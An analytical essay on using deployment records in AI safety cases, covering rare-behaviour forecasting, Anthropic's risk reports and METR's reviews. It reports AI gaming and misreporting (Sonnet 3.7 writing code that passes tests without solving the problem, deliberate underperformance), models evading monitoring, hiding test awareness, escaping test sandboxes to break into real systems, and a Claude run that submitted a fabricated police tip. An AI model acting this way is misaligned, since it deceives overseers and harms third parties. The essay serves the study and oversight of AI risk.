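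The second condition, that people use the software in the same way, can fail even if the weights never change. Users learn new methods from one another, and companies connect models to new tools. A new default can change how a model is used within days, as happened when GPT-5 began automatically selecting when to reason. After that, an ability that mattered only in long reasoning would have had far more chances to appear.

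Ladkin and Littlewood also require the software to begin each run in a known state, so that earlier runs don't affect later ones. A new chat with no memory of earlier conversations comes close to meeting this requirement, but an agent that keeps notes or works on files it changed yesterday does not. One could treat the agent's whole history as a single trial, but this would greatly reduce n.

Reliable recording of failures may be the hardest condition to meet, because a harmful answer from an AI model can look like a successful session. Someone who asked for dangerous instructions and got them has no reason to complain, and the harm may happen months later, where the developer can't see it. Automated monitoring helps, but a monitor built to recognise known kinds of misuse may miss misuse that depends on an unknown ability.

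When conditions change, the engineering standard requires analysis and testing to support a proven-in-use claim, according to Omron, which makes industrial control equipment. An AI developer could similarly rely on deployment records for established uses and run new elicitation tests whenever a new tool or scaffold changes how people use the model.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

The rule of three treats every trial as a yes or no, so it ignores how close the model came to causing an incident. Jones and colleagues use that information. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it will show a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. A query can have an elicitation probability above zero even if it never produces the behaviour in a small test.

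For a specific sentence, a tester can calculate this probability directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. Otherwise, the tester has to ask the same query many times and count. The method then has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend it to rarer queries.

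The straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is one half:

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

If the tester asked each of 1,000 queries only once, the behaviour would almost certainly not appear, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate. But the forecast from the pattern in the table is that a deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces the behaviour about one in every ten times it is asked, a problem that the clean record would not reveal.

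Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each substance with a version of Claude that was not trained to refuse. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety assessment, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

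These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when some query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do in practice.

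The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend to billions of queries, since this requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That is plausible, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, which on that scale is about twice as far as they checked. They also fit the line to only ten points, so a few unusual queries in the test can change its slope.

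The forecasts still depend on a stable pattern of use. In each experiment, the small test and the simulated deployment drew queries from the same pool, and the researchers state that they did not study shifts between the two. They note that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may use it in new settings. Even if people kept asking the same things, a new scaffold could raise the elicitation probability of every query and make the old line wrong.

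The tester must also name the behaviour in advance, because nobody can calculate the probability of an output they haven't thought to look for. For known dangers, though, the method has an advantage over a deployment record when companies replace models quickly. A tester can run 1,000 queries on each new model before its release, and again when a new scaffold comes out, without waiting for millions of people to use the model.

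## How published safety cases use deployment experience

A forecast from 1,000 queries covers one danger that a tester has already identified. To justify releasing a model, a developer has to combine many such forecasts with other evidence, and a safety case is one way to do that. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to keep each one up to date from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

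*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could write a safety case about cyberattacks. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check. One narrow claim might be that the model scored below a certain level on a set of hacking puzzles. The developer then explains why the narrow claims support the broad one, and lists "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

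### The inability argument

The template uses an *inability argument*, which holds that the model cannot do the harm even without any safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case of the same kind for a widely deployed model. Goemans and colleagues chose this argument because it is the simplest and best understood, and they wrote in 2024 that developers mostly relied on it, openly or implicitly. In simplified form:

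1. Experts identify the easiest ways the model could contribute to serious harm. One is helping a technical person with no security training to attack critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
2. Testers choose tasks that stand in for this work, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a deliberately vulnerable system.
3. The model scores below an apprentice's level on those tasks.
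4. The testers brought out as much of the model's ability as the scenario requires.
5. So the model can't give this help, and a model that fails in the easiest scenarios is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

An undiscovered ability most obviously invalidates the claim about elicitation, because it means the model's score is too low. Goemans and colleagues attribute such failures either to testers who didn't try hard enough or to a model that underperforms on purpose. They offer no support for their assumption that these are the only important causes.

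How hard testers should try depends on the attacker. For a sophisticated one, they should keep improving prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until more work brings little benefit. Even then, attackers may keep better methods secret, and a government may have private data on software flaws that would make fine-tuning more effective. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a cautious threshold:

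highest acceptable test score = dangerous score − safety margin

In the earlier invented example, the dangerous score was 60, the testers got 55 and the model was capable of 70. A margin of 10 points would have lowered the limit to 50, so the model would have failed the test. If the testers had got only 45, the model would have passed despite being just as dangerous. To be safe in every case, the margin must be at least as large as the evaluator gap, which nobody knows.

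The argument can also fail if the model has a dangerous ability that the chosen tasks don't test. A model might do badly on every hacking puzzle and still be able to help with a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues accept that testers may not foresee such attacks, so they rely on monitoring after release, with one procedure for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline quickly. Even their inability argument therefore depends partly on observed use. They give two reasons these safeguards could fail: the harm could come faster than the response, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

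Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. In a report quoted by the radio station WDBO, Anthropic says the safeguards on its older models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. For today's models, which can help with complex research, the evidence is "no longer certain", and the company cannot give the same assurance. It now restricts a wide range of biology questions in models such as Claude Fable 5.

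### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

One of the most detailed published arguments from deployment is in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026. It concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research or hiding flaws in code. The report has the structure of a safety case. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible" and supports this with four main claims:

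- Its training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently in many situations.
- Its tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- Opus 4.6 is too limited to carry out ambitious harmful plans under Anthropic's monitoring.

Experience with earlier models supports the claim about training. The argument can be reconstructed as follows:

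1. People have used Anthropic's earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, very widely and sometimes for high-stakes work.
2. If any of those models had consistently pursued dangerous goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs.
3. It saw none.
4. So those models probably had no such goals, and Anthropic's way of training models tends not to produce them.
5. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities.
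6. So Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have such goals either.

How much the record proves depends on how likely the warning signs were. Let p be the chance, before looking at the record, that a model has dangerous goals, and let s be the chance that a model with such goals would have given itself away by now. If a model without them never raises a false alarm, then after a clean record the chance that the model has dangerous goals is:

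p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

With an invented starting chance of 10%, the results are:

| Chance that a dangerous model would have given itself away | Chance that the model is dangerous, after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 10% |

Anthropic gives no such figure, but it describes how it monitors its employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, a second model checks at least 10% of the code edits Claude makes and the commands it runs. This model flags about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filter and summarise these, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

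In a trial on invented attacks, the checking model caught 91%. If it examined one action in ten and caught 91% of the bad ones it examined, it would catch a single bad action about 9% of the time, but at least one of 50 independent bad actions about 99% of the time. The real detection rates could be higher, because the checker also reads earlier actions in a session, or lower, because Anthropic did not test the filter that comes after it. Either way, this kind of monitoring is much better at detecting repeated bad behavior than a rare bad action.

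Anthropic warns that the argument cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires a similar predecessor that is not dramatically less capable, and a record without serious warning signs despite good visibility and an active search for problems. Anthropic also acknowledges that someone could have tampered with the new model's training data, and that a model that had decided never to risk getting caught might leave a clean record for many months. It thinks the second possibility is very unlikely at the current level of capability, because it would expect to see less carefully hidden failures first.

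Anthropic was previously more reluctant to use this kind of evidence. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), it left out most post-release evidence so that the analysis could also cover similar later models, which would have no deployment record at first.

### METR's review

METR examined an unredacted copy of the report and published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, and METR made one minor criticism less specific to protect confidential details about training.

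METR did not accept that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the new one. It judged the changes in scale and training too large, based partly on private information. It wanted experimental evidence that changes of this size don't greatly affect a model's behaviour.

METR instead drew some confidence from the new model's own record. It wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations". METR doesn't say how much this record raised its confidence.

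A few weeks without such demonstrations is weak evidence that a model has no important undiscovered abilities. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and METR submitted its review for publication checks 27 days later, on 4 March. If people find half of a model's abilities in six months, as in the earlier illustration, they would have found only about 10% by then. The proof of the Erdős problem came four to eight weeks after the model's release. But people would probably have noticed an easily found and widely useful ability within a month, so METR was right to give the record some weight.

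This evidence also came too late to support the decision to release Opus 4.6, but it could help Anthropic decide whether to keep the model available or whether to trust a similar successor. Before a release, a developer has only the records of earlier models and of its own pilot use, so it can hardly avoid relying on the disputed claim that the new model is similar to earlier ones.

### Inclination and ability

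A model that never attacks a computer network may be unwilling to do so or unable to, and nobody can tell which just from the absence of attacks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, separates the two by asking how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

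If a new model makes half as many attempts but succeeds four times as often, the chance of harm doubles. This is how Anthropic could call Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, in a passage that *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces. (A model is "aligned" to the extent that it tries to do what its developers intend.)

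Ordinary use provides much better evidence about a model's inclinations than about its abilities. A model that does office work for months has many opportunities to lie about its results, and some users would notice if it did so regularly. But in those months it may never have tried its best to break into a network. In cases of misuse, the inclination that matters is the user's, so a clean record may only mean that no attacker has yet learned what the model could do.

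But a clean record is good evidence of a model's inclinations only if the model can't hide its misbehaviour. If evaluators underestimated its ability to deceive, the evidence about both its inclinations and its abilities would be weaker. METR was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. In preliminary results, it had found that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring even with their written reasoning turned off. It also criticised Anthropic for measuring such abilities without strong elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning.

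METR had a similar objection to the evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't work as an AI researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether, with better scaffolds and tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three initially said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the final count was zero. METR was concerned that they might have felt some pressure to change their answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its assessment of the risks from automated research.

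Sixteen people who use a model every day may be good judges of how it performs with the methods they know, but asking them is a poor way to find abilities that none of them has seen.

### After Claude Mythos Preview

The claim of similarity was much harder to support two months later. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the difference in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than between its previous releases, so it gave the argument from past models less weight. It kept the argument because it judged that the parts of development most important for alignment had changed less. It also put more emphasis on ability, arguing that models up to Opus 4.6 couldn't reliably have hidden dangerous goals across so much use.

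The earlier calculation can show what giving the argument less weight means. Suppose that a clean record has reduced the chance that the old model is dangerous from 10% to 1.1%. Let r be the chance that the new model is so different that the record tells us nothing about it. Then the chance that the new model is dangerous is:

(1 − r) × 1.1% + r × 10%

The result is 2.0% if r is 10% and 5.5% if r is 50%. A doubtful comparison still provides some reassurance, but the remaining risk comes mostly from the possibility that the comparison fails. More months without incidents from the old model would hardly reduce that risk.

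Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but higher than for previous models. It had better monitoring and more alignment tests than in February, so it did not rely only on its earlier conclusion. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5, the form for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Its deployment record therefore can't show much about what the underlying model would do in those fields without the safeguards, however many people use Fable 5.

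The argument appeared again in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered events up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains that the argument became one of four supports for the claim that the newest models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread but undiscovered misalignment. The central claim was now that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. Many of the other claims treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence, which works only if the models can't hide their misbehaviour.

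In his critique *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic admits this dependence and lists the claim about covert capabilities among its concerns. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably still true but will become less so. He doubts some of the evidence because a model that knew it was being tested could hide the ability the tests are meant to measure.

| Report | Newest models covered | Role of experience with earlier models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
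|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Supports one of four main claims | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Kept, with less weight | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | One of four supports for one claim | Low |

The August rating of "low" is a step up from "very low", as the blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's claims implied a very low risk, but that it chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. Evidence about ability was also getting weaker. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage on Model 2 in which Anthropic reports less confidence than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Model 2 was for internal use only,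 so it would never have a public record of its own.

### Whether anyone notices an incident

Every version of the argument depends on Anthropic noticing warning signs. In October 2026 the company disclosed that it had taken more than two months to notice one. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and submitted the form.

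The page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September.

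That was 72 days after the model sent the tip, longer than the average time between Anthropic's main model releases. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If Anthropic had summarised Haiku 4.5's record in August, it would have counted this run as uneventful.

The tip came from an internal test, so it was not part of the record of customer use. But a company should be able to see its own tests better than anything else its models do. Anthropic had a full record of the event in its logs and still didn't notice it for ten weeks. In February, Anthropic had written that it would expect to hear indirectly from affected users about many highly consequential incidents, but the people affected here were police officers who never saw the message and so couldn't alert Anthropic.

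A false tip in a spam folder is a minor incident. A major one would be harder to miss, so this case is limited evidence about catastrophes. However, the argument from past models relies on early, minor warning signs, which are easy to miss.

Anthropic had also been slow to notice more serious events. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

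Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found these break-ins only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI, and asks whether it would notice if its models misbehaved. His question is fair, but he treats 141,006 as the number of runs with an open internet connection, while Anthropic gives it as the number of runs it reviewed. The incidents involved six runs, but six divided by 141,006 isn't a meaningful rate, since many of the reviewed runs may have had no way to reach the internet.

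Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The company also searched the transcripts of other recent tests and found that models had used several faulty settings but had not compromised any system outside the test environment.

A developer could estimate how many incidents it misses by planting harmless fake ones and counting how many its staff and software catch. Anthropic did this for one part of the process when it tested its code checker. METR recommends testing Anthropic's review processes more broadly and extending monitoring of Claude Code from about 10% to nearly 100%.

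### What real use adds

Despite these problems, deployment gives safety cases evidence that tests can't supply. Millions of users bring tasks, files and habits that no test team would think of. Outsiders, for example, wrote the prompt "Let's think step by step" and the one that produced the Erdős proof. Users also have no release date to meet, so they have less reason than a developer to stop looking once results seem good enough.

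Real tasks also avoid the risk that a model will recognise a behavioural test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing this in its reasoning. Researchers found out only by examining its internal activity. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in deployment. METR's main disagreement with the February report was about this problem.

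Deployment can show whether models behave differently in use than in testing. In an appendix, Anthropic reports that its past models did not behave very differently across internal testing, internal use and public use. The less serious problems it saw after release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code that passes a test without solving the problem, had generally appeared in testing too. This is one of the better uses of a deployment record, because it checks whether tests predict real behaviour rather than treating the record as a substitute for tests. However, a model that misbehaved only when the stakes were high could still pass this check.

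Anthropic estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are also studying its released models in ways that could reveal serious misalignment. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse by people, describing operations in areas from fraud to surveillance that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that monitoring catches some real misuse, but not what share it catches.

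Anthropic acknowledges that it can see much less of how governments and other AI companies use its models than of how its own employees do. METR wanted the report to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards.

### Keeping the case up to date

A developer can make a safety case less vulnerable to undiscovered abilities by reporting capability as a lower bound. It would give the model's score on a task along with the scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and any fine-tuning, rather than claim that the model can't do the task. Outsiders could then see which methods the testers had not tried. Goemans and colleagues recommend documenting the elicitation and having independent reviewers read the report and the transcripts.

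Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but wrote that the model was "clearly under-elicited" and that it didn't trust the result. After METR objected that the score was missing, Anthropic confirmed privately that it was low. A reader who saw only the low score might have taken it as evidence that the model lacked the ability. Publishing a detailed account of the best elicitation methods could help attackers, but METR's access to the unredacted report shows that a developer can share such details with a reviewer without publishing them.

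METR also asks for predictions that someone could prove wrong. For example, a developer could state that its model will fail at a certain kind of ten-hour task even after fine-tuning, and invite others to prove it wrong. Outsiders could then test the inability claim while the model is still in use.

#### Staged release

Developers can also release a model in stages. Anthropic's own staff use a new model before the public does, usually for several days or weeks before it becomes a common default. With Mythos Preview, the next stage was a small group of outside customers. Problems that appear in an early stage affect fewer people, and the developer can still stop the wider release.

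Small deployment stages mainly reveal common problems, so a pilot without incidents mostly shows that the model is safe for its pilot users. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in one session in 10 million. A pilot with 100,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a public service with 10 million sessions a day has a 63% chance on the first day. The pilot's odds would improve if its users were experts in the relevant field, since they would far more often try things that could reveal the ability.

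#### Re-testing and triggers

Even a careful test goes out of date when someone invents a better scaffold. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards and developer forums for new methods. They also want a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change.

Anthropic's February report includes a table of circumstances that would call its conclusions into doubt unless the company investigated further. Some of them bear directly on undiscovered abilities:

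| Assumption in the report | What would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities are sensitive enough | A new method cuts the failure rate on any sabotage test to less than half that of Opus 4.6 |
| The model isn't hiding its abilities | Scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly fall, with no harmless explanation |
| Progress is gradual | A new model gets at least 5 times as much reinforcement learning, or a gain worth 5 times the computing power |
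| Monitoring shows what the model does | A new model works in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour |

These conditions are more useful than a general promise to stay alert, because outsiders can argue about whether something has met them. But the condition on failure rates is less sensitive than it looks. If Opus 4.6 succeeds on 10% of a test's tasks, it fails on 90%, and a new method would have to bring failures below 45%. A method that raised success from 10% to 50% would be a very large discovery but wouldn't meet the condition. A condition based on the gain in percentage points would detect such a method.

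Triggers also work only if someone notices the triggering event. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had earlier overlooked, in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. Regular reviews help because they don't depend on a triggering event. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic expected to write a new report every three to six months. At its recent pace, it releases one to three main models in that time. It also publishes a system card with each model, but the card covers only some aspects of risk.

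Finally, the developer has to act on what it learns. Withdrawing a popular model costs money and annoys customers, so Goemans and colleagues list the incentive to keep it available as a defeater. A developer can at least withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did when it suspended Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June, or add safeguards without removing it.

### Why open weights need more testing first

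Most of these remedies fail once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can copy the files, run them on private computers and pass them on, so the developer can't take the model back. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight and a more thorough study of the risks. They also warn that monitoring may not catch harm from later uses of an open model in time.

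The developer of an open model also has to consider more methods. Users can fine-tune the weights however they like, including to remove safeguards, so the safety case has to rest mainly on what the model cannot do. Those limits have to hold even for methods that people will invent years later.

Suppose a score of 60 is dangerous, the best known elicitation method gets 40 from a model, and better methods add 5 points a year. If the model is hosted, its developer can test it again each year and restrict it when the score reaches 50 or 55. If the weights are public, the model will reach 60 after four years, and the developer can do nothing about the copies. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore needs to know before release how far elicitation could eventually raise the score, while the developer of a hosted model needs to know only how far it could rise before the next test.

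The developer of an open model also has less deployment data to learn from, because it has no logs of what people do with the model on their own machines. Outside researchers, who can't lose access to the weights, may well find dangerous abilities that the developer missed, but by then the only defences left are outside the model, such as fixing the software it could attack.
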